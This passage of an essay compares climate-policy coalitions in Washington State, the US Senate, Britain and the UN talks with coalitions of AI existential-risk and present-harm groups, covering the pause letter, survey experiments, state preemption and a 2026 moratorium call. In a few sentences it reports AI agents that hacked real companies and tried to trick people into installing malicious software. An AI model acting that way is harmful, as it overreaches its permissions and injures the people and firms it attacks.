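Several of these groups belonged to the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, which wrote its own measure and put it on the ballot two years later. Initiative 1631 would have started at the same price, $15 a ton, from 2020, but raised it by only $2 a year until the state met its climate goals. The larger change was that the alliance brought a wide range of communities into the drafting early, and Native American tribes played a large part, according to Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018). Audubon's *People Power vs Corporate Funds Tested Washington Carbon Fee Vote* also lists health professionals, businesses and faith leaders among the supporters. The spending plan had something for each of these groups, but voters rejected the measure.

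| Year | Measure | Where the money would go | Who decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Initiative 732, a carbon tax | Back to taxpayers, mainly through a lower sales tax | Voters | Lost, 40.75 to 59.25 per cent |
| 2018 | Initiative 1631, a carbon fee | 70 per cent to clean energy and transport, 25 to waterways and forests, 5 to poorer communities and displaced workers | Voters | Lost, 43.44 to 56.56 per cent |
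| 2021 | Climate Commitment Act, a cap with auctioned allowances | Clean energy, transport and polluted communities | Legislature | Passed |
| 2024 | Initiative 2117, repeal of the 2021 law | None | Voters | Lost, about 38 to 62 per cent |

The 2018 result, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 1631, Carbon fee*, was 2.7 percentage points better than the 2016 result, or about 75,000 extra votes out of some three million. This difference doesn't measure the value of a broad alliance, because several other things changed too. The oil industry spent about $31 million against the 2018 fee, roughly twice what the fee's supporters raised and many times what opponents had spent in 2016. The 2016 vote took place in a presidential year and the 2018 vote in a midterm. The alliance may have added much more than 2.7 points, with the advertising cancelling most of the gain, or it may have added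 nothing.

Economists who compared the votes precinct by precinct found that the 2018 fee did better than the 2016 tax in liberal areas and worse in conservative ones. They also estimated that the campaigns cut support for carbon pricing by about 20 percentage points, which fits the fall in support for the 2018 fee from 50 per cent in an October poll.

Perhaps neither the alliance nor the wording mattered much. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters' Tax or Fee* (2018) points out that Washington's voters reject most initiatives that ask them to pay a new tax or fee. If that is the main reason, both campaigns lost because they asked voters to approve a demand that would cost those voters money.

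Carbon pricing did better in Washington's legislature, which passed the Climate Commitment Act in 2021. The law caps the emissions of large polluters and makes them buy allowances. Its alliance of supporters was different from the one behind the 2018 fee. BP, which had spent millions of dollars fighting the fee, supported the new law. Front and Centered, a coalition of community groups that had campaigned for the fee, opposed it because trading could let plants near poor neighbourhoods go on polluting. The law was more complicated than the 2016 tax, and the left was less united behind it than it had been behind the 2018 fee.

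In 2024, opponents who blamed the law for high petrol prices tried to repeal it, but voters rejected the repeal by a wide margin. By then the auctions had raised more than $2 billion, and tribes, unions, transport agencies and businesses all had projects to defend. Voters also seem to favour keeping existing law, since the majority voted no in 2016, 2018 and 2024, and each time a no vote left the law unchanged.

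Bauman's plan failed because it relied on conservative votes to replace missing allies, and it got too few of them. The alliance's plan failed even though it reunited most of those allies. The two votes don't show how a narrow demand would have done with everyone's support, because its narrowness helped drive the allies away.

### The deal that died in the Senate

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) tried to avoid the voters by drafting a national cap-and-trade law, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. It launched in January 2007 with more than two dozen chief executives and the leaders of large environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members paid $100,000 a year, and their leaders took part in a long negotiation over the draft. The environmental groups expected the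 companies to bring in Republican votes.

The partnership published its blueprint in January 2009, days before Barack Obama took office. On 26 June the House passed a bill along those lines by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against. In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote.

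In the best-known diagnosis, *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Skocpol (2013) argued that the partnership spent its effort on an agreement among insiders and left ordinary people with nothing to fight for. The environmental groups were also in a weak position inside the deal. A company could help write the bill while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such fallback, so they repeatedly agreed to free permits and other concessions.

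One campaign for the cap-and-trade bill sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising with the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". But it did not explain how the bill would help families, and Skocpol thinks this was hard to do because most of the bill's details concerned deals between industries. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 per cent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

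This coalition's lobbyists knew exactly what they wanted, and their demand was more than a thousand pages long by the time Congress had finished with it. But the coalition's slogan was so vague that its supporters didn't know which version to tell their senators to vote for.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010, during the same recession and in the same Congress. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, organised in dozens of states on a total budget of $47 million. Its members signed a detailed common programme, including a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could buy instead of a private one. When the Senate rejected the public option, the coalition dropped it and kept pressing for the rest of the law.

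The climate movement had no such group. Left-leaning organisations had disliked the bargain with polluters from the start, and in spring 2010 they were especially angry that the Senate negotiators would give up the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate greenhouse gases. After BP's oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico that April, the movement's wings could not agree on anything to push for. Skocpol criticises the left as well as the insiders, because the left's leaders never asked whether they might have helped pass a weak law and strengthened it later.

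Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight* (2013) describes a panel at which environmental leaders discussed Skocpol's report. One panellist was Lee Wasserman, director of the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had commissioned the report. Skocpol says the fund left the conclusions to her. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben, quoted by DeSmog, wrote that Skocpol "performs a real service" by helping to work out what went wrong.

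A more sceptical reply, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, argues that if there had been no filibuster, or no recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising the partnership's clever strategy. The recession is a weak explanation, since health reform passed despite it. The filibuster is a stronger one. An earlier cap-and-trade bill won 48 votes to 36 in 2008, with several senators absent, and the Democrats gained seats that November. Under a simple majority rule, some climate bill would probably have passed.

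The comparison with health reform is also flawed, because cap-and-trade needed Republican votes from the beginning. Health reform passed the Senate on Christmas Eve 2009, when the Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 seats. After they lost one in January, Democrats could still approve the Senate's bill in the House and then change it by simple majority. Cap-and-trade could not pass with Democrats alone because their senators from coal and oil states would never vote for it. Grassroots pressure might have held wavering Democrats, but it is hard to see how it would have won Republican votes in the year of the Tea Party. Skocpol says much the same about how far the Republicans had moved, and admits that the failure was in one respect quite unsurprising. Senate insiders whom Skocpol and a colleague interviewed also dismissed the health coalition's work as unimportant, though they had reasons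 to prefer an account that credited them instead.

However, the partnership's leaders knew about the filibuster when they chose their demand in 2007. They counted on Republican support that was already disappearing. John McCain had sponsored cap-and-trade bills and supported the policy as the Republican candidate for president in 2008, but two years later no Republican senator would vote for any version.

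Skocpol recommended that the next coalition choose a policy that ordinary people could understand and profit from. One example was a 39-page bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, under which the government would have sold permits to energy companies and sent most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. Skocpol expected the annual payments to create a large group of voters who would defend the policy, as pensioners defend Social Security.

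The two Washington initiatives each tried half of this idea. Initiative 732 returned the money but had no broad alliance, and Initiative 1631 had the alliance but did not return the money. Canada's experience is less encouraging. From 2019 its federal government collected a charge on fuel in most of the country and paid most of the proceeds back to households. The charge stayed unpopular, apparently because people noticed the price of petrol more than the payments. In 2025 a new prime minister, Mark Carney, set the charge to zero.

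### Just Stop Oil's one demand

The British group Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, had hardly any money or allies by comparison. It asked the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, a specific demand that the government could grant and that was much more moderate than the group's name. Its members blocked roads, threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* and interrupted Wimbledon. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of them to between four and five years in prison.

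In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would stop its protests because the government had adopted its demand. Labour had won the July 2024 election with a manifesto promise not to issue licences to explore new oil and gas fields. Few protest groups see a governing party's programme match their own wording so closely.

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined how much credit Just Stop Oil could claim for this. Two of the three disclose that they have belonged to other civil disobedience groups. They found that Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage over three years than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but most of it concerned the disruption. About 14 per cent of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Even the *Guardian*, which was fairly sympathetic, stated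 the demand clearly in only two of 34 articles in June 2023, down from 19 of 27 in April 2022.

In July 2023 the researchers asked 250 people, who weren't a representative sample, about Just Stop Oil. 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its aims reasonably accurately. The rest either didn't know or thought it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels immediately, as its name suggests. In a separate survey, 16 per cent of the public and 33 per cent of Labour voters viewed the group favourably.

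The group therefore had a precise demand that hardly anyone knew about. Even if a coalition words its demand carefully, people may judge it by its name and what its members do on television.

In May 2023 more people supported the demand for a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July the balance had reversed. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change. The Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, was calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" and defending new drilling as protection against Russia. Berglund and colleagues think voters were following the government rather than reacting to the protesters, since most people did not know what the protesters wanted. By February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again, with support at about its earlier level.

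Berglund and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to say whether any party, including Labour, would have taken a different position without the group. The best evidence that its campaign changed Labour's policy is the growth in press coverage. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a wave of protests. But the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced more than 100 new licences on 31 July, which would have drawn heavy coverage anyway.

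The timing suggests that Just Stop Oil had a fairly small effect. It did not yet exist in May 2021, when the International Energy Agency published a route to net zero emissions that needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved, or later that year, when Labour's leaders came out against the proposed Cambo oil field. Other campaigners have their own account of the victory. *How We Won, How We Build On It* is by Harris, Hampton and colleagues, who work for groups such as Oil Change International and Friends of the Earth Scotland. Just Stop Oil may have made it harder for Labour to drop the promise quietly, but it also gave the Conservatives a reason to attack the promise.

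The promise was also narrower than it sounded, because it covered licences to explore new fields, and companies that already had licences could still develop theirs. In October 2026 the government allowed production at the Jackdaw gas field, which had received development consent in 2022, according to Full Fact's *Has the government issued new licences to explore new oil and gas* (2026). By 20 November it had not decided on the larger Rosebank oil field.

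A bill the government introduced that month would end new exploration licences by law. It would also create Transitional Energy Certificates, which allow drilling next to existing fields and could release about 60 million barrels of oil, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands* (2026). When ministers first proposed the certificates in November 2025, the trade press saw them as a retreat, as in Offshore Engineer's *Britain Eases Opposition to New Oil, Gas Permits*.

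Even so, this is the most solid result in the four cases. The last licence dates from 24 May 2024, six weeks before the election, and Full Fact can check the promise against a public record, which would also show if a later government resumed licensing.

#### What the motorway blockade did for Friends of the Earth

An unpopular group can still increase support for more moderate groups on the same side. This is called a positive radical flank effect, and the effect is negative when the more extreme group reduces that support. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Over about two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, and to identify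 with it more.

The effect was statistically clear but small, and the survey could not rule out that people who began following climate news that fortnight had heard more about both groups as a result. Support for climate policies rose too, but the researchers put that down to the UN climate summit held at the same time, because the rise was not linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil.

An earlier experiment found that a radical group made a moderate one more popular when the radical group's tactics were extreme, but not when only its agenda was. If that holds for AI, a group's demand for a permanent ban won't by itself make a coalition that asks for a pause look more reasonable. The experiment also gives no reason to invite a disruptive group into the coalition, because the effect depends on the public seeing a difference between the two.

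British climate groups managed something like this division of labour. Extinction Rebellion gave up its more disruptive tactics and drew 30,000 people to a peaceful protest in April 2023, while Just Stop Oil, which shared many of its members, continued disruptive protests that led to arrests. Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* describes the relationship as symbiotic. One drawback was that the disruptive actions got more coverage that month, although the peaceful march was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest.

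### A split over markets and a shared number

The international climate movement divided over how to solve the problem. The Climate Action Network, founded in 1989, is a large federation of environmental organisations that lobby at the UN climate talks. Many of its bigger members accepted carbon markets as part of a treaty and worked to tighten the rules. Others thought the markets let rich countries pay for permission to pollute.

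At the talks in Bali in December 2007, about 30 of these critics founded Climate Justice Now! as a rival network. Its first members included Friends of the Earth International and the peasant farmers' movement La Vía Campesina, according to the World Rainforest Movement's *Coalition created to intensify actions to prevent and respond to climate change*. Climate Justice Now!'s *Founding Statement* (2007) condemns carbon offsetting and other "false solutions", a phrase that Washington's left would also use about the 2016 tax. Anyone who joined the email list had to support the network's principles, which included leaving fossil fuels in the ground. The Climate Action Network could include people who disagreed about capitalism, whereas the new network put a shared analysis ahead of size. It still grew to several hundred member groups.

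At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the mainstream campaign called for a "fair, ambitious and binding" deal, while justice groups marched behind the slogan "System change not climate change". Nobody could grant the justice groups' demand, and governments could agree with the mainstream one without doing much.

The 1.5-degree target that later brought the climate movement's wings closer together came from governments. Small island states, some of which could disappear under rising seas, argued that the usual target of 2 degrees above pre-industrial temperatures was too weak, and their delegates used the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". In Copenhagen they got only a promise to consider it later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits countries to hold warming well below 2 degrees and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5.

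Each wing had its own reason to adopt the number. For the islands it meant survival, justice groups used it to measure how much rich countries still had to do, and mainstream lobbyists could compare national plans with it. It left open whether to use carbon markets, who should pay and what should happen to capitalism, so it worked as an incompletely theorised agreement, which people can support without agreeing on the underlying principles.

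In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. School strikers put those dates on their placards. The International Energy Agency based its finding about new oil fields on the same calculation, so even a demand as local as Just Stop Oil's can be traced back to the temperature limit that island diplomats had argued for in Copenhagen.

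Agreeing on the 1.5 degree limit did not ensure that anyone kept to it. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times. The Paris limit refers to a long-term average, but the world is almost certain to pass that as well. No single government has clearly broken the limit, and every government can say it is pursuing efforts to meet it. Oil companies and governments can also easily adopt the phrase. Shell has described its targets as consistent with 1.5 degrees. Harris and colleagues quote the British government's North Sea plan of November 2025, which introduced the certificates for more drilling, as taking a "1.5°C and climate science aligned approach" to oil and gas.

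The temperature limit united many more people than the licensing ban did, but a single minister can be held responsible for a licence. The climate movement gained the most from the limit when someone used it to justify a smaller demand directed at a specific decision-maker.

### What carbon has and AI lacks

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and that will still be true in 20 years, so campaigners could demand a tax, a cap, a licensing ban or a temperature limit and still be talking about the same problem. The closest equivalent for AI is the computing power used to train a model, which inspectors could count. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, so a strict limit may become loose within a year.

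AI safety also has no equivalent of the 1.5-degree warming limit. The IPCC began work in 1988, and by 2018 it could tell governments how much they had to cut emissions to limit warming to a given level. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence on AI risks for governments, but it doesn't set a limit, and its contributors couldn't agree on one. Experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are likely. A coalition could invent a number, but it would have no way to calculate from it what to demand about particular data centres or models.

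Climate campaigners have also been able to lose and try again. Washington State got its law five years after the first initiative failed. People who think AI could become uncontrollable within a few years can't count on a third attempt, so they have more reason to accept an imperfect demand that might pass now.

AI campaigners have some advantages over climate campaigners. Carbon prices raise the cost of driving to work, which probably defeated both Washington initiatives. A halt on training new frontier models wouldn't take anything away from most voters, although a ban on using existing models would. Only a few companies build frontier AI, while every household burns fuel or depends on someone who does.

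AI is also less partisan so far. Sanders and Bannon can share a stage, a pairing American climate campaigners haven't had for years. But climate wasn't always partisan either, and opponents made it partisan within about two years of McCain's campaign. A coalition that relies on support from both parties may soon lose it.

The licensing ban has no easy counterpart in AI. Britain can refuse to license oil fields because the oil lies under its own seabed, but a company that can't train a model in one country can train it in another and sell it back over the internet. The nearest equivalent for a single government would be to restrict which models companies may sell within its borders, or to refuse to permit a data centre.

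## How existential-risk and present-harm groups cooperate and split

In 2023, AI campaigners disagreed about what the problem was, whereas climate campaigners had agreed on the problem but not on how to solve it. By the autumn of 2026, some digital-rights, labour and consumer groups were demanding a halt to frontier AI, citing the threat to humanity as one reason. Others shared most of their concerns but were still making different demands.

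### The quarrel over the pause letter

The 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. Three days after it came out, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, distanced themselves from the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team and left the company after a dispute over the paper.

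The best-known criticism of existential-risk groups is that talk of extinction distracts people from current harms. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" addressed none of these harms, and listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. That was an overstatement, because the letter called for liability when AI causes harm and mentioned the risk of machines flooding the world with propaganda. But it did not mention the workers who filter violent material out of training data, or the artists whose pictures companies had taken. The only immediate action it called for was a pause in training more powerful models.

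Gebru and colleagues also argued that phrases in the letter such as "powerful digital minds" make a product sound more capable than it is, which leads people to trust ChatGPT too readily and to blame the software instead of the firm that built it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

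Finally, they distrusted the people behind the letter. They described the institute as longtermist, meaning it gives great moral weight to people who might live far in the future. They associated longtermism with hopes of enhanced "posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the people AI is hurting now. They wanted those people, including migrants, content moderators and gig workers, to have a say in the rules.

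The letter's critics wanted a law that would make builders document their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products do. They also rejected the idea that the race to build larger models was inevitable, which the letter's writers could have agreed with. The two sides wanted different regulation from different people and suspected each other's motives, so they didn't write a joint text.

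### Replies to the distraction argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from media articles in which critics made it, then checks each step. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The other premise is that anything with those effects distracts from the harm AI does today.

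Their reply on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also point out that powerful industries dominate policy debates anyway, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by downplaying danger.

They have less evidence about how companies frame the debate. They give two examples, which aren't enough to establish what a whole industry does: Google's chief executive apologised for biased images, and OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's contracts stopped staff from reporting safety risks to regulators.

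California Governor Gavin Newsom has been cited as an example of a politician who ignores future risks, because in 2024 he signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. He became a weaker example in September 2025, when he signed a law on frontier AI. Two weeks later he also signed a law on companion chatbots, which addresses a present harm. One governor's record can't settle whether attention to one kind of risk prevents action on the other, but in this case it didn't.

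Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. A regulator worried about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think this achieves nothing. If the regulator can fund only one programme, the two camps are competing.

Other critics said that existential risk was too speculative to deserve the attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* called for "serious discussion about actual risks" in place of fearmongering. *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before it is safe to ignore. This is a good reason to keep extinction on the agenda, but it doesn't determine how much time a legislature should spend on it.

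Gebru and colleagues' ideological objection proves less than they wanted. An AI that killed everyone would kill people alive today, so people can oppose it without caring about digital people in the distant future. A warning can also be right even if the people who give it have strange hopes. Motives still matter to a coalition, because a partner with different long-term aims may accept a settlement that the others would refuse.

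The present-harm critics' claim that powerful systems were "imaginary" has held up worst, since it was easier to believe before OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026. Their point about accountability has held up much better, because someone has to answer for what those agents did, and only the company that built them can.

### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

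Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be.

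People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third it rose by 0.12, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

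One result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, run partly to check the earlier results, showed no such drop. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers and weaker evidence that there is no effect.

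Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of doing so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as similar if they happened. In 2024, at least, present-harm groups were describing the danger that the public found more believable.

Each participant read a few headlines once, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Participants also rated the risks separately, so they could give every one a high score. A foundation with one grant to award or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose among them.

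That last point matters most because critics mainly criticized institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weaken the claim about individuals but notes that they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

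The evidence about institutions is indirect. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding. But an organisation can keep its funding and still have less than it would have had otherwise. A survey of newspaper readers can't test the claim properly. A researcher would have to count grants, committee hearings and regulators' staff before and after the spring of 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the extinction statement.

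### Agreeing on an act without agreeing on the reason

People who disagree this much can still ask for the same thing. Cass Sunstein developed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to explain how judges with opposed views of justice decide cases together. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. People can support the same law for different reasons: some think they have duties to nature, others worry about ecological stability, and others hope that an obscure plant will contain a medicine.

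Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, on why the commission that wrote American sentencing guidelines based them on past practice. Breyer challenged listeners to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and then compare lists with their friends. The lists wouldn't match, so the commissioners didn't try to produce such a ranking.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, advises people who disagree about an abstraction to move to something more particular. Many coalitions do the opposite. When members can't agree on a law, they often look for a vaguer statement they can all sign.

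Vague sentences produce a different sort of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. Legislators agree that safety rules should be "feasible" and leave officials to fight over what that means. These agreements are useful because they can last a long time, but they can hide large disagreements about particular cases (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). "AI should serve humanity" and "safe AI" are agreements of this type.

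Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to bring together AI policy researchers who worried about near-term problems and those who worried about long-term ones. This was two years before the pause letter, when the dispute was still mostly among academics. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when people must act quickly and can't resolve their disagreement soon.

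One argument for cooperation is that a divided field would have little influence, because policymakers would treat it as a set of interest groups. One example given is nanotechnology, where a public row between two leading scientists in 2003 turned a complicated subject into a choice between two sides. By contrast, the American scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and kept in touch with colleagues in the Soviet Union, and they helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

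These examples are only moderately encouraging. The opponents of missile defence were technical and social scientists with links to policymakers, whereas a coalition of teachers, parents and AI researchers would have to build both agreement and links from scratch. The treaty also lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

Stix and Maas suggested several places where the two camps could cooperate:

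- norms on when researchers should publish work that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI, where both camps had already worked together for years
- policies against AI-generated disinformation
- limits on technology that lets governments or companies steer what people think

The reasons would differ. Someone who opposes surveillance today might want the last of these to protect citizens from hidden manipulation, while a longtermist might want it out of fear that one generation could use such tools to lock in its values permanently.

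Stix and Maas also raise the main objections to their own proposal. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute can break suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. If the camps agree quickly on one policy, they might never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer a better one. If they word the agreement loosely, they get a principle such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and still discourages people from arguing about what they mean. Stix and Maas call that the worst of both worlds and recommend staying close to practical policies.

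The disputes tend to return. Supporters of the nuclear freeze got along well until the campaign asked Congress to stop funding particular missiles. In AI, existential-risk and present-harm groups have agreed most successfully in a case where they only had to oppose something.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Almost everyone who wanted restrictions on AI stood to lose something. Child-safety groups wanted to defend state laws on chatbots and deepfakes, musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI copies of people's voices, and existential-risk groups expected states to regulate frontier companies before Congress did. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose the provision.

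A compromise could then have split the alliance. Two days before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Ted Cruz, the main Senate sponsor of the ban on state AI laws, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. The deal would have given parents and musicians much of what they were asking for while still blocking the frontier-AI laws. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and campaigners argued that companies would use this clause against nearly any rule. Blackburn dropped the deal and put forward the amendment that removed the ban.

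The margin overstates the victory. Even Cruz voted for the amendment, because the ban had clearly lost by then. The deal is a better measure of the alliance's strength. The alliance lasted at least partly because the offer was bad, and Cruz might have done better with an unqualified exemption for children's safety.

Late in 2025, Republican leaders tried again to pass a ban on state AI laws but failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In the December order that created the task force to sue states, President Trump also told officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety protections in place. Blackburn had briefly accepted a similar offer.

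California and New York both enacted frontier-AI laws in 2025. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest such state laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They cited AI agents that had hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this a "warning shot". If the 2025 ban had passed, the state laws would have been unenforceable.

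### Rights groups ask for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, civil society organisations called for a global moratorium on frontier AI. The signatories say they work on digital rights, labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, environmental justice and civil liberties, but they don't list existential risk. Present-harm groups had therefore written their own demand, and it was close to that of the existential-risk camp.

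In the text that Media Rights Agenda published, the signatories say developers at some of the largest firms now accept that AI should slow down. They call this a "significant admission", but not a reason to rely on voluntary promises. They cite both existing harms and the threat to humanity, and compare AI with medicines, aircraft and controversial weapons, which governments already regulate with binding rules.

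In 2023, Gebru and colleagues argued that alarm about powerful AI was hype that made the technology look more capable than it was. The September signatories instead treat the companies' own alarm as evidence against the companies, so they can cite the risk of extinction without trusting anyone who profits from AI.

The admission was partly real. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked only for the means to slow down, but the chief executives who spoke up in September backed a slower pace.

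The signatories ask governments to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding treaty, companies to stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models, and investors to pause funding and disclose their holdings. The opening sentence calls for a stop to development, deployment and sale, but the request to governments lists financing instead of deployment. It is therefore unclear whether governments should take existing models out of use.

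The moratorium would last until five conditions were met. They divide quite neatly between the camps.

| Condition | What would have to happen | Who mainly wants it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent oversight and certification | Assessors test models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and certified models can be contained and shut down | Both camps |
| Transparency on safety | Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, and report incidents, known risks and failed tests | Both camps |
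| Human rights and environmental checks | Companies prevent harm throughout their supply chains, and firms and executives face civil and criminal liability | Present-harm groups |
| Ban on dangerous capabilities | Governments prohibit systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself too fast to contain | Existential-risk groups |
| Controls in critical sectors | Governments strictly limit AI in areas such as health and finance | Present-harm groups |

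The conditions also reveal a hidden dispute over what the moratorium must achieve. Suppose governments agreed on certification and banned uncontrollable systems, but refused to make executives criminally liable. Many existential-risk groups would probably say the moratorium had done its job, while a labour or environmental group could object that one condition was unmet. Conversely, companies might meet strict rules on supply chains and hospitals while nobody knew how to control a self-improving system.

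For now the two camps don't have to face this, because no government has granted the moratorium. The call has fewer signatories than many existential-risk petitions but covers more subjects than most of them.

### Distrust the companies, believe the danger

Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group, has run well-known campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and warfare. When the company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, the group's director, Evan Greer, responded in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer called their claim to know best "horseshit", but wrote that people should believe them about the danger and that unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty "if not humanity itself".

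Greer asked for strict regulation rather than a pause. She wanted it to hold companies responsible for harm they have already caused and to prevent more, and she wanted lawmakers to consult independent experts and the communities AI affects most. She did not want Congress to pass a law that would undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, or protect the largest companies from competition.

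That limit is an obstacle for any coalition that wants a halt. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so many existential-risk groups see powerful open models as especially dangerous. Greer thinks a rule against them would hand the market to the companies she distrusts most. The two sides agree about the danger and the companies but would still oppose each other on a bill to restrict open models.

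#### Four nonprofits in a San Francisco court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

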